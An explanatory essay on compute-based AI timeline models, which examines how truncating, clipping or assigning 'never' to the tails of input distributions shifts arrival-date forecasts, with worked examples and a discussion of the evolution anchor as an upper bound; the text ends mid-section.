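# Truncation, upper bounds and the probability of "never" in AI timeline models

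## What a timeline model takes in and what it gives out

An AI timeline model turns estimates of what drives AI progress into a forecast of when some advanced form of AI will arrive. The inputs are uncertain quantities, such as how much computation it takes to train the system, how much money companies will spend, and how fast chips and algorithms improve. The output is a range of arrival dates, each with a probability, and usually some remaining probability that isn't assigned to any date.

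Forecasters define arrival differently. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report gave most later models their structure, forecast "transformative AI". In the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she told Daniel Filan that she meant software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Others forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do practically every cognitive task as well as a human professional. AGI is the more demanding standard, so dates for the two aren't directly comparable.

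### Distributions and Monte Carlo simulation

A probability distribution divides 100% among the possible values of an unknown quantity. When the quantity is an arrival date, the distribution is easiest to read as a cumulative curve, which gives the probability that AI has arrived by each year. In a 2022 summary of Cotra's report, the research group Epoch AI lists three points on her curve: about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

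Percentiles come from reading the same curve in reverse. The 10th percentile is the year in which the curve reaches 10%, which for Cotra was 2031. Her 50th percentile, or median, was 2052. Her 90th percentile can only be given as "after 2100", because the curve had reached 78% when the forecast stopped. The remaining 22% includes both arrival after 2100 and no arrival at all, and the curve doesn't show how it is split between them.

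The tails of a distribution are the thin stretches at either end. In a distribution over dates, the right or upper tail covers the late years. Inputs have tails too, some of them very long. Modellers measure a training run's compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and they count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Cotra told Filan that her distribution for the compute needed to train transformative AI spans about 22 OOMs.

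Because several inputs are this uncertain, modellers usually combine them by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, runs the model forward with those values, and records the year in which AI arrives. It repeats this thousands of times, with new values each time. The share of runs in which AI arrives by 2050 is the model's probability of arrival by 2050. Each run must stop at some final year, called the horizon year, which is often 2100. If AI hasn't arrived by then, the run has no arrival year to record.

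Tom Davidson published the results of 10,000 such runs in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). The 20th percentile fell in 2032, the median in 2043 and the 80th percentile in 2070, while the 90th was given as "≥ 2100", so between a tenth and a fifth of the runs ended with no date. The later percentiles are also further apart, with 11 years between the 20th and the median and 27 between the median and the 80th. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, explains this pattern in its own model by noting that growth in compute and human labour slows further out, so the same uncertainty spreads over more years. Three extra OOMs of required compute add three years when supply grows by one OOM a year, but thirty when it grows by a tenth of an OOM a year. A small change at the top of an input's range can therefore move the late dates by decades.

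The draws also need not be independent. Davidson linked low training requirements to fast growth in investment, reasoning that spending grows more easily from a low base, but suspects the links between inputs are too strong, which would push too many runs towards the extremes.

### Requirement and supply

Compute-based models share a simple skeleton. On one side stands the training requirement, the compute that would suffice to train the AI in question with the algorithms of a stated year, usually 2020. On the other stands the supply of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson writes the supply to the largest training run as a product:

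effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Better algorithms raise the software term, better chips raise FLOP per dollar, and bigger budgets raise the last. Because the terms multiply, their growth rates add. AI arrives when supply meets the requirement. (Cotra let algorithmic progress lower the requirement instead of raising the supply, which comes to the same thing.)

If supply grows at a steady rate, the waiting time is the gap in OOMs divided by the OOMs gained each year. The language model GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, so a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP leaves a gap of 12 OOMs from that starting point. If supply grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, or 0.56 OOMs, the wait is about 22 years and AI arrives around 2042. If it grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, or 1.03 OOMs, AI arrives around 2032. If growth stops after ten OOMs, supply never meets the requirement,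 however long the simulation runs.

The skeleton estimates when someone could afford the training run, and Cotra used that date as a proxy for arrival. She told Filan that the proxy could be too late, because a collection of specialised systems might transform the economy before any single model could. It could also be too early, if compute became affordable while the right data and training environments were still missing. A commenter on Cotra's post *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) argued that the framework can account for this second problem, since someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck can put a lot of probability on very high compute requirements. That is convenient, but the upper tail of the requirement then includes doubts that have little to do with compute.

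### The two models that set the pattern

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the requirement by comparison with biology. She wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know whether transformative AI within 10 to 20 years was plausible enough to change its spending. She took the brain to perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and guessed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need to be about ten times larger. The hard part was estimating how much training such a model would need, which depends heavily on how long it must act before it gets feedback on whether it did well. Cotra called this the effective horizon length. She weighted six "anchors" by judgement and reserved 10% probability for the chance that all of them were too low.

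| Anchor | What stands in for the training run | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
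| Genome | Model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than every anchor | none | 10% |

Cotra projected the supply by extrapolating three trends, each up to a limit. Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and spending would double every two years after 2025.

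The weights are the most subjective part. Cotra told Filan that giving every anchor equal weight hardly moved the median but changed the probabilities for the next five and ten years quite a lot. The middle of a forecast can therefore seem stable while its ends depend on judgement calls. Cotra cared most about the early end because Open Philanthropy's decisions depended on it. She therefore didn't look deeply into factors that would lengthen the late tail, such as the possibility that the largest training runs might take many years to execute even once somebody could pay for them. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), repeats the report's own warning that it probably puts AI too early over the next few years and too late beyond 50 years.

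Davidson's Full Takeoff Model kept the basic structure of Cotra's model and nearly the same distribution for the compute requirement, but changed how the supply of compute grows. In Cotra's model the trends continue until they hit their ceilings, whereas in Davidson's, progress in chips and algorithms responds to research spending, and AI that can already do part of the work speeds up the rest. To model that feedback, Davidson needed another uncertain input, the gap in effective compute between AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could perform all of them. The best guess was 4 OOMs, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. The median date was 2043, compared with 2053 for biological anchors. Davidson also reran the simulation with a median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶. This moved the median date 10 years earlier, to 2033, and the 90th percentile at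 least 46 years earlier, from "≥ 2100" to 2054.

### How the two forecasts have aged

Both models are now out of date as forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits Cotra with predicting that AI would improve mainly because companies trained with more compute, and with coming close on both the growth of spending and the fall in the price of a FLOP. Cotra's big error was underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, relying mostly on one study of image classifiers and then adjusting its figure towards slower progress, but the measured rate for frontier AI was about 200%. With these factors multiplied together, effective compute grew 10.7 times a year, where Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6. These are the two rates in the worked example above.

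That diagnosis seems right but incomplete. It draws on John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which fed newer data into Davidson's model and widened the gap between the growth figures to about 12 times a year against 2.5. Faster growth alone moved the date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also lowered the requirement to about 2 × 10³² FLOP, almost 4 orders of magnitude below Davidson's figure, based on what AI systems could already automate. That change alone moved the date to 2032. Both inputs were off, and correcting the requirement moved the date slightly more. With both changes and some allowance for limits on spending, Crox arrived at roughly 2030.

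Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the 2026 median. Astral Codex Ten quotes an explanation from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that the model took the price of compute and the rate of algorithmic progress as single values, not distributions. Using a single value is equivalent to truncating a distribution on both sides at that value. Every run therefore used the same slow rate of algorithmic progress, and running more simulations could not produce the faster one.

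The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) still simulates a supply of effective compute rising towards a requirement, but it sets the requirement by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, without reference to the brain. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) adds two more ways to set the requirement, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. The group also states that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes any future in which governments slow it down.

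### Three decisions at the edges

The modeller has to decide where an input's range ends, whatever evidence sets its middle. A ceiling on spending or on algorithmic efficiency caps supply, and every run whose requirement is above that cap changes from a late arrival to no arrival.

A modeler who sets an upper limit must also reassign the probability that lay beyond it. If Cotra had deleted the 10% she kept for requirements above every anchor and scaled up the rest to total 100%, her chance of transformative AI before 2050 would have risen from about 47% to about 52%, with no new evidence about AI.

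Last, the modeller decides how much probability to assign to "never". In a shorter post from 2023, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson notes that the requirement distribution can include a bucket for the possibility that no amount of compute would be enough with 2020 ideas. Any undated probability lowers the maximum height of the cumulative curve, and a forecast that leaves more than half of its probability undated has no median year.

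## Four ways to treat values beyond a limit

Suppose the distribution for a training requirement has a long upper tail. If F(x) is the probability that the requirement is x or less, the tail above some limit b has probability 1 − F(b). A modeller can leave this tail uncut, truncate it, clip it, or assign its probability to "never". Each choice reflects a different belief about what the tail means, and truncation changes the forecast for the next ten years as well as for later dates.

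An example with invented numbers makes the differences easy to check. Let x be the requirement as a power of ten, so that x = 33 means 10³³ FLOP, and give x a normal distribution with mean 33 and standard deviation 4. The supply of effective compute is 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026. It rises by 0.5 OOMs a year for ten years and by 0.1 OOMs a year after that, so it reaches 10³² in 2036 and 10³⁸·⁴ in 2100. Every requirement then has an arrival date:

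x from 27 to 32: year = 2026 + (x − 27) / 0.5

x above 32: year = 2036 + (x − 32) / 0.1

Supply takes two years to meet each extra OOM of requirement before 2036 and ten years afterwards. A limit of 10³⁷, which supply reaches in 2086, is one standard deviation above the mean, so F(b) is 84.1% and the tail contains the other 15.9%.

| Treatment of the tail | Arrival by 2036 | Median | 90th percentile | Arrival by 2100 |
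|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncut | 40% | 2046 | 2097 | 91% |
| Truncated | 48% | 2038 | 2074 | 100% |
| Clipped | 40% | 2046 | 2086 | 100% |
| Sent to "never" | 40% | 2046 | no date | 84% |

### The tail above the limit

**Leaving the distribution uncut** keeps the probability up to any value x at F(x) and the qth percentile at F⁻¹(q). A modeller who does this takes the tail literally, which in the example includes a 2.3% chance that the requirement exceeds 10⁴¹ FLOP, a level supply wouldn't reach until 2126. This is the right treatment if somebody has thought about those values and finds them possible. Often, though, a forecaster has only picked a median and a plausible range and fitted a normal curve to them, so the tail is a by-product of the curve's shape.

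Even the uncut version loses some arrival dates if the simulation stops in 2100. The 9% of runs still unfinished by then would all finish later, because supply in the example never stops growing. A modeller who labels them "never" adds an assumption that isn't in the inputs.

**Truncated.** The modeller deletes the tail and divides every remaining probability by F(b):

F_trunc(x) = F(x) / F(b) for x up to b, and 1 above it

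Dividing by 0.841 means multiplying by 1.19, so the chance of arrival by 2036 rises from 40% to 48%. The new median is the old 42nd percentile, about 10³²·², and the median date moves from 2046 to 2038.

Resampling gives the same distribution as truncation. The computer draws a value, discards it if it is above b, and draws again until it gets one that isn't. The probability that the final value is at or below x is F(x) from the first draw, plus (1 − F(b)) × F(x) from the second, plus (1 − F(b))² × F(x) from the third, and so on. This series sums to F(x) / F(b), which is the truncation formula.

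Truncating at b means conditioning on the requirement being no higher than b, as a modeller should after learning that and nothing else. If someone proves that the requirement is no higher than b, lower values become more likely and the eight-year shift is correct. But if b is just where the modeller stopped, or where a chart's axis ended, the forecast moves eight years earlier without any evidence. Truncation spreads the tail's probability over the values below b in proportion to the probability they already had, so the largest amounts go to the values that were already most likely, which may be far from b.

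**Clipped.** The modeller replaces each draw x by the smaller of x and b:

F_clip(x) = F(x) for x below b, and 1 from b onwards

The distribution below the limit doesn't change, so the median stays at 2046. The 15.9% of probability above the limit moves to 10³⁷. This makes the cumulative curve jump from 84% to 100% in 2086, so every percentile above the 84th has that date.

A lump in a single year is usually an artefact, but clipping is exactly right when a second method limits how much compute the AI could require. Suppose F is the compute needed to build the AI by extending present methods, and a second method would certainly work at 10³⁷ FLOP. Developers would use whichever method needs less compute, so the actual requirement is the smaller of F and 10³⁷ FLOP. F may still exceed 10³⁷ FLOP, in which case the AI requires 10³⁷ FLOP.

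The choice between truncating and clipping, which changes the median by eight years, depends on what F was meant to describe. If F describes whichever method needs the least computation, then learning that some method works at 10³⁷ rules out all higher values, and the modeller should truncate. If F describes only one particular method, learning of another that works at 10³⁷ doesn't change F but provides a fallback, so the modeller should clip. The argument that evolution's computation must be enough because evolution produced intelligence could support either treatment (whether it justifies a maximum at all is a separate question).

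**Sent to "never".** The modeller leaves everything up to b alone and gives the tail no date:

F_never(x) = F(x) for x up to b, and F(b) for everything above it

The curve now levels off at 84.1%, so the 90th percentile has no date. This treatment suits a limit that is the most a method or budget could ever reach. It would be a mistake if values slightly above the limit only meant waiting a few more years. In the example, supply passes 10³⁷ in 2086 and keeps growing, so calling the tail "never" requires a further reason to think that compute beyond that point wouldn't help.

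Cotra treated the top of the requirement distribution this way. If the requirement exceeds the evolution anchor, which has a 10% probability, the model assumes no transformative AI for the rest of the century. Cotra calls this assumption somewhat conservative. To show this 10% on a chart, Cotra used an arbitrary "dummy distribution" to the right of the others. Its position has no effect on the dates. The chart appears to spread the 10% over particular compute levels, but the model treats it as a single remainder with no date.

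Truncation and "never" are two settings of a single formula. Let n be the total probability of "never", and spread the rest below the limit in proportion to the original curve:

F_n(x) = (1 − n) × F(x) / F(b) for x up to b

Setting n to 1 − F(b) leaves the lower part of the curve unchanged, and setting n to 0 gives truncation. Intermediate values are also allowed, and n = 10% gives a median of about 2043 in the example. Truncation therefore assigns "never" a probability of zero, and a modeller who truncates for convenience makes that assumption without arguing for it.

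How much the choice of treatment matters depends on the question. The uncut, clipped and "never" versions give the same probability of arrival within the next ten years, and only the truncated version differs. For arrival by the end of the century, the clipped and "never" versions differ by 16 percentage points but have the same median, so comparing medians alone would not show the difference.

### Values below the present supply

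The lower end of the distribution has a different problem, because we already have evidence about it. The normal curve in the example puts 6.7% of its probability below 10²⁷ FLOP, the amount available in 2026. If the requirement were that low, the AI should already exist, so its absence contradicts those values.

A simulation that ignores this doesn't crash. It finds that supply exceeds the requirement in the first year and records an arrival in 2026, so 6.7% of the runs pile up at the start date. In effect the model has clipped the lower end by accident. Truncation is more sensible here, since there is a real observation to condition on. With a lower limit a, the formula is:

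F_low(x) = (F(x) − F(a)) / (1 − F(a)) for x above a

Removing the values below 10²⁷ moves the uncut median from 2046 to about 2049. Truncating at 10³⁷ as well gives a median of 2041, compared with 2038 for the upper cut alone. The lower cut makes the median later and the upper cut makes it earlier, so a median that looks reasonable may combine a justified correction with an arbitrary one.

The lower limit also has to rise over time. In the example, supply reaches 10²⁹ in 2030. If the AI still hasn't arrived by then, the values between 10²⁷ and 10²⁹ are ruled out too, and the median moves from 2049 to 2054. A modeller who keeps the old lower limit in an update ignores four years of evidence.

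A hard cut assumes that the AI appears as soon as supply meets the requirement, so it rules out values slightly below supply and leaves those slightly above untouched. But a requirement slightly below present supply is still possible, because somebody has to attempt the training run with suitable data, and it may take several tries. And if a slightly larger run would have been hugely profitable, some company would probably have paid for it already, which is evidence against requirements slightly above present supply.

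Cotra built the lower end around that second argument. The reference point was AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, which took about 10²³ FLOP and roughly a million dollars to train. AI companies could have spent far more than that, and Cotra expected that they would have done so if a transformative model, or even one with massive economic impact, had been a few OOMs away. Cotra therefore set the probability of requirements below 10²³ FLOP to roughly zero, left values above 10²⁷ alone, and let the strength of the evidence fade between the two on a logarithmic scale. On the natural reading, this multiplies the original density by a weight w:

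w(x) = 0 below 23, (x − 23) / 4 from 23 to 27, and 1 above 27

So 10²⁴ keeps a quarter of its original density, 10²⁵ keeps half and 10²⁶ keeps three quarters, before everything is scaled up to total 100%. Cotra calls this "truncate and renormalize", but only the part below 10²³ is strictly truncation. The rest is a rough Bayesian update, where w(x) stands for how likely the world would be to look as it does if the requirement were x.

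In the worked example, the median depends more on which side of present supply the weight ramps up than on whether the cutoff is gradual or hard. With a ramp like Cotra's, which rises from zero at the present supply of 10²⁷ to full weight at 10³¹, the median is in the middle of 2054, five years later than with the hard cut. A modeller who worries mainly about delays between having enough compute for a run and making it work might instead put the ramp below supply, from 10²³ to 10²⁷. The median is then about 2047, roughly seven years earlier than with the first ramp and also earlier than with the hard cut. The surviving values below 10²⁷ need some rule for turning them into future dates, but the median doesn't depend on that rule.

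Of the two, Cotra's direction seems better supported for 2020, when the largest training runs cost little relative to what big companies could afford. The argument weakens once companies are spending close to their limits, because there are fewer untried runs that somebody would obviously have paid for. A modeller who reuses the four-OOM ramp today has to justify its width again.

There is another step that is easy to miss when the distribution is a mixture of several hypotheses. Cotra's cut removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime anchor and about 10% in the short-horizon one, and less than 5% in each of the others. A hypothesis that gave a lot of probability to values now ruled out has made a worse prediction, and it should lose weight relative to its rivals. If w₁ is a hypothesis's original weight and k₁ the share of its probability that survives, its new weight is:

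new weight = w₁k₁ / (w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + …)

If two hypotheses start at 50% each, and one loses 30% of its probability while the other loses nothing, rescaling them together gives weights of 41% and 59%. If the modeller instead rescaled each curve separately and mixed them half and half again, the evidence favouring the second hypothesis would be lost.

The plotting software rescaled each curve automatically, so the lifetime anchor looked narrower and taller on the charts, and therefore more certain. Cotra warned readers about this effect and took the loss into account when setting the weights by judgement. The lifetime anchor got 5%, partly because of what Cotra describes as almost a factor of two against it from this argument. The formula gives a factor of about 1.4 for a 30% loss, so Cotra reduced the weight somewhat more than the formula would have. The difference can't have changed much, because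 the weight was so low.

The floor applies only to the algorithms of the stated year, which for Cotra is 2020, so the requirement for a later year can fall below 10²³ FLOP. A model that lowers the requirement over time must apply the floor only once, to the 2020 values. If it reapplied the floor every year, it would ignore any algorithmic progress that takes the requirement below 10²³ FLOP.

### Conditions that involve several inputs

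When a model has several inputs, a set of values can contradict what we see today even if each value is reasonable alone. Davidson ran into this with the gap between the compute needed for 20% automation and for full automation. The 20% requirement is the full requirement minus the gap, both in orders of magnitude. A full requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP and a gap of 4 give 10³² FLOP for 20% automation. A full requirement of 10³⁰ and a gap of 6 give 10²⁴, less than the largest training run Davidson cites, about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With those values, AI should already have been doing a fifth of all cognitive work.

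Davidson's simulation discarded any set of values implying that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy's tasks, or more than 5% of the tasks in research and development on AI hardware and software. It then drew new values until neither threshold was exceeded. The 1% threshold had some empirical basis. Davidson estimated that automating 1% of cognitive tasks would be worth about half a trillion dollars a year, while estimates of the AI market at the time ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion. The thresholds describe 2023, so anyone who reruns the model has to update them.

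Davidson kept the training requirement at its original value when redrawing the others, because its distribution came from Cotra, who had already reduced the probability of low requirements given that transformative AI didn't exist. Redrawing the requirement as well would have counted the same evidence twice.

As a side effect, the redraw lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3, although Davidson had no new evidence about the difficulty of the last 80% of tasks relative to the first 20%. When the requirement is low, only small gaps are compatible with the present, so in those runs the redraw replaces large gaps with small ones. The condition is tighter than subtracting the gap from the requirement suggests, because the model's code places the easiest tasks one and a half gaps below the full requirement. At a requirement of 10³⁰, even the best-guess gap of 4 OOMs would put the start of automation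 at 10²⁴, within reach of the AI of the time.

A small example shows how the exemption changes the result. Suppose the requirement is 10³⁰, 10³⁴ or 10³⁸ FLOP and the gap is 2, 4 or 6 OOMs, with all nine combinations equally likely. Suppose also that present AI rules out any combination in which the 20% level needs less than 10²⁷ FLOP. That eliminates the two that pair a requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP with a gap of 4 or 6 OOMs.

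| | Chance that the requirement is 10³⁰ | Average requirement | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the condition | 33% | 10³⁴ | 4.0 OOMs |
| Redraw both inputs | 14% | 10³⁵·¹ | 3.7 OOMs |
| Redraw the gap only | 33% | 10³⁴ | 3.3 OOMs |

(The requirement averages are averages of the exponent, and the match with Davidson's 3.3 is a coincidence.) When the computer redraws both inputs, each of the seven surviving combinations is equally likely, and the distributions of both inputs change. When it keeps the requirement fixed, only the gap's distribution changes. The condition also correlates inputs that were independent, since a low requirement now always comes with a small gap. Davidson had already built in a moderate correlation of that kind, and the redraw strengthens it.

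Let C be the condition. Redrawing both inputs gives each pair of requirement r and gap g a probability proportional to p(r) × p(g) if the pair satisfies C, and zero otherwise. Redrawing only the gap divides this by P(C | r), the chance that a random gap satisfies C at requirement r. Each requirement then keeps its original probability, even if very few gaps would make it consistent with the present.

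Davidson's exemption addresses a legitimate worry about double-counting, since Cotra's argument also appealed to the absence of AI with massive economic impact. But automating 1% of tasks is a much smaller impact, so its absence is stronger evidence. The redraw rule therefore uses some new evidence, which strictly should have made low requirements a little less likely again. A cleaner method would start from the requirement distribution before Cotra's adjustment and apply all the evidence about present AI once, to all the inputs together. This takes more work, and it's unclear how much it would have changed Davidson's dates.

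The rule was only supposed to keep the model consistent with 2023, but the smaller gap did change other outputs. With every input at its best guess, Davidson's model takes about five years to cross the gap. Davidson attributes a drop to about four years to the smaller gaps, and a further effect brings the median to about three. With the requirement and everything else fixed, a smaller gap also delays arrival, because AI able to do part of the research comes later and has less time to speed up the rest.

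The redraw will also shift an input that has no part in the condition if it correlates with one that does. The practical safeguard is to publish each input's distribution after the redraw next to the original, as Davidson did for the median gap. A modeller should also check that a redraw can always succeed. If an exempt input has a value that no combination of the others can reconcile with the present, the computer will keep redrawing forever.

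Davidson's inputs were bounded even before this rule. For each one except the training requirement, Davidson chose a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. Half the draws fell between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. In the notes to the version on Open Philanthropy's website, Davidson points out that no draw can fall outside the range, which makes extreme outcomes rarer, counteracting the correlations that make them more common. How far the two effects cancel is unknown.

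The instructions for the code describe those ranges differently. Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* treats the aggressive and conservative values as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a distribution, which would leave 10% of the probability outside them. This makes little difference for one input, but with ten independent inputs, the chance that at least one falls outside its range would be 65%, compared with zero in the report's version. The repository is marked "work in progress", so the two descriptions may belong to different stages of the model. Anyone reproducing the results has to find out which one the code follows.

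### What software does under each name

Programs use different words for these operations, and the words don't always match everyday usage. Squiggle, a programming language for probabilistic estimates, has functions called truncate, truncateLeft and truncateRight. If the distribution is a list of random samples, Squiggle removes the samples beyond the limit. If it is a curve defined by points, Squiggle cuts the curve at the limit. In both cases, what remains becomes the whole distribution.

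The Python library squigglepy takes much of the same approach as Squiggle, but its limits, lclip and rclip (for left and right), clip values instead of truncating the distribution. With an upper limit of 5, any draw above 5 becomes exactly 5. Replacing truncateRight with rclip when translating a Squiggle model into squigglepy therefore changes the forecast. In the worked example, the median would move from 2038 to 2046, and 15.9% of the runs would have the same arrival date, 2086.

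SciPy, the standard scientific library for Python, has a truncated normal distribution called truncnorm. It takes limits in standard deviations from the mean, so the limit in the worked example is 1, because 37 is one standard deviation above 33. A modeller who enters 37 puts the limit 37 standard deviations above the mean, at 10¹⁸¹ FLOP, and the program runs without an error but cuts nothing. Clipping requires a different function, NumPy's clip.

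Statistical software often says "censored" where this terminology says "clipped". Wolfram has a TruncatedDistribution, whose density inside the limits is a constant multiple of the original, and a separate CensoredDistribution for the other case. The documentation for PyMC's *Truncated*, part of a Python library for Bayesian modelling, prints the general formula with two limits:

density inside the limits = original density / (F(upper) − F(lower))

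Outside them the density is zero. With no lower limit, F(lower) is zero and the formula reduces to division by F(b).

Two R packages sample from the truncated distribution in different ways. One, in the source file *R/dist_trunc.R*, uses rejection sampling, which draws again whenever a value falls outside the limits. It sets a maximum number of attempts to prevent the endless loop described above. The other package's function *dist_truncated* uses inverse transform sampling. With only an upper limit, it draws a random number u between 0 and F(b) and returns F⁻¹(u), so every draw is valid the first time. The methods give the same distribution and differ mainly in speed. In the worked example, rejection needs about 1.2 draws for each one it keeps, so the extra work is negligible, but it would need about 100 if the limit left only 1% of the distribution.

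Filtering can also break the correlation between inputs. If the tenth draw of the requirement is paired with the tenth draw of spending growth, deleting some values from one list and closing the gaps mismatches the pairs. The modeller has to delete or redraw the whole run, as Davidson's rule did for everything except the requirement.

The modeller can implement "never" without a special function by drawing from the uncut distribution and recording no arrival date for any run above the limit. However, many programs skip blank entries when they calculate a percentile. This truncates the distribution, and the median in the example returns to 2038. Recording the date as infinity avoids this because the run is still counted.

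You can check whether a program truncates or clips a distribution, whatever the operation is called, by drawing 10,000 values with an upper limit of 37 and counting how many equal 37. A truncated distribution will give practically none, and a clipped one about 1,587.

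## Setting a maximum for the compute that advanced AI could need

A modeller who truncates or clips the training requirement needs a reason to think values above the limit are unlikely. The usual reason is the evolution anchor, an estimate that about 10⁴¹ FLOP of computation went into the evolution of human intelligence. Natural selection produced that intelligence without a designer, so the same amount of computation might be enough for a developer too.

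### How the sum reaches 10⁴¹

Cotra multiplied the number of animals alive at any moment by the computation each performs per second and by the number of seconds since neurons appeared.

Most animals with neurons are tiny, so Cotra took nematode worms as typical. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² of them are alive at a time, and Cotra used 10²¹. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, from which Cotra estimated roughly 10⁴ FLOP per second for each worm. Animals split from other complex life about 600 million years, or 10¹⁶ seconds, ago.

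10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Including large brains barely changes the estimate. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each would together perform 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, slightly less than the worms' 10²⁵, and there were no people for nearly all of the period. Rounding 600 million years to 10¹⁶ seconds understates the total by about a factor of two, but this matters little when the worm population alone is uncertain by a factor of 100.

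Cotra's model treats 10⁴¹ as the middle of a distribution, not its maximum. Cotra combined the uncertainty in each input with a further spread of about 5 orders of magnitude, skewed towards lower values because less compute than evolution used might well be enough. Cotra also saw fairly simple ways to improve on evolution, which would justify moving the whole distribution down. But the 10⁴¹ estimate leaves out the precursors of neurons and the compute needed to simulate the DNA of very simple animals, which would move it up. Cotra treated the two corrections as cancelling out and called this "an easy fudge".

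### Whether developers can search as well as evolution did

Treating this sum as a maximum assumes that developers with 10⁴¹ FLOP could search for intelligence at least as efficiently as natural selection did. It also assumes that neurons account for nearly all of the computation, that evolution's success wasn't a fluke, and that human-level intelligence is enough to transform the economy. The critics mostly don't dispute the last assumption.

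There is good evidence that AI training can use computation more efficiently than evolution did. AlphaStar's training run used less computation than one second of evolution, so by the anchor's logic it should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, equates GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training with about two seconds of evolution. Cotra adds that evolution was wasteful in ways a developer could avoid. Population sizes depended on how many animals a habitat could feed rather than how many were needed for the search, and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. This evidence supports 10⁴¹ FLOP as a maximum but also makes it a poor estimate of the actual requirement.

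This maximum could fail if the designs that work are outside the range developers search, because more compute wouldn't find them. Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report, argues that evolution explored a much wider range of designs than the algorithms of 2020 allow. Brains, for example, have elaborate feedback connections and wiring that changes over a lifetime. Lin proposed estimating the size of evolution's search space and the compute needed to search it by brute force, but nobody has estimated either.

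Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long warned about the technology's dangers, made a related objection. He expected the exact GPT architecture, scaled up to the size of a brain, to level off not far beyond GPT-3. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky considers something close to that architecture a strong contender, though he doesn't defend the exact one. Later progress favours Karnofsky because descendants of GPT-3 have gone far beyond GPT-4, but their training has changed enough that Yudkowsky's narrower claim remains untested.

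Even if developers can search this well, the bound covers only compute, not data or training environments.

### What it costs to simulate the world

The evolutionary anchor counts the computation done by animals' neurons but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects that computing how an animal's neurons fire also requires computing what the animal senses, just as training a Go program requires a board. The extra compute could be trivial or enormous, depending on how detailed the simulated environment has to be.

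Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running it for all of evolutionary history would add 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and that running the hardware behind one simulation of the Earth's atmosphere for the same period would add 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. 10⁴¹ FLOP is more than a hundred billion times larger than either figure.

At the other extreme, a blogger who writes as "meanderingmoose" argues that a true upper bound requires simulating molecules, since DNA is what evolution actually changes. The estimate allows one FLOP per atom per second:

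10¹⁰ people × 10²⁸ atoms × 10⁶ for everything else × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁶⁰ FLOP

Ahuja and Schmidt think one FLOP per atom is far too low and see no basis for the factor of a million. But not every atom in every person mattered to the evolution of intelligence, so the total may still be too high.

One reply to Sempere is that if simulating the neurons takes 10²⁵ FLOP per simulated second, the environment can use another 4 × 10²⁴ without changing the order of magnitude. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so this allows nearly 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for each square metre, or roughly a good graphics card for every ten-metre square. That seems enough for a world as detailed as large animals can perceive, but it isn't enough to give every worm its own detailed surroundings. Using 10¹¹ FLOP per second for the surroundings of each of 10²¹ nematodes would raise the total by 7 OOMs,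 to 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

Others in that discussion doubted that the squares could be kept separate, because animals and weather cross their borders. They also pointed out that the compute needed to simulate environments may fall more slowly than the compute needed for training. Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress comes from machine learning, and physics simulations may not improve as quickly.

The obvious next step is to find the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on this and made little progress. They also noticed that success would partly defeat the purpose. The anchor is persuasive because evolution really happened, and a simplified world replaces that fact with a guess about what could have.

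### Bounds from sunlight

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, bounded evolution's computation by the energy available to it. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information:

minimum energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

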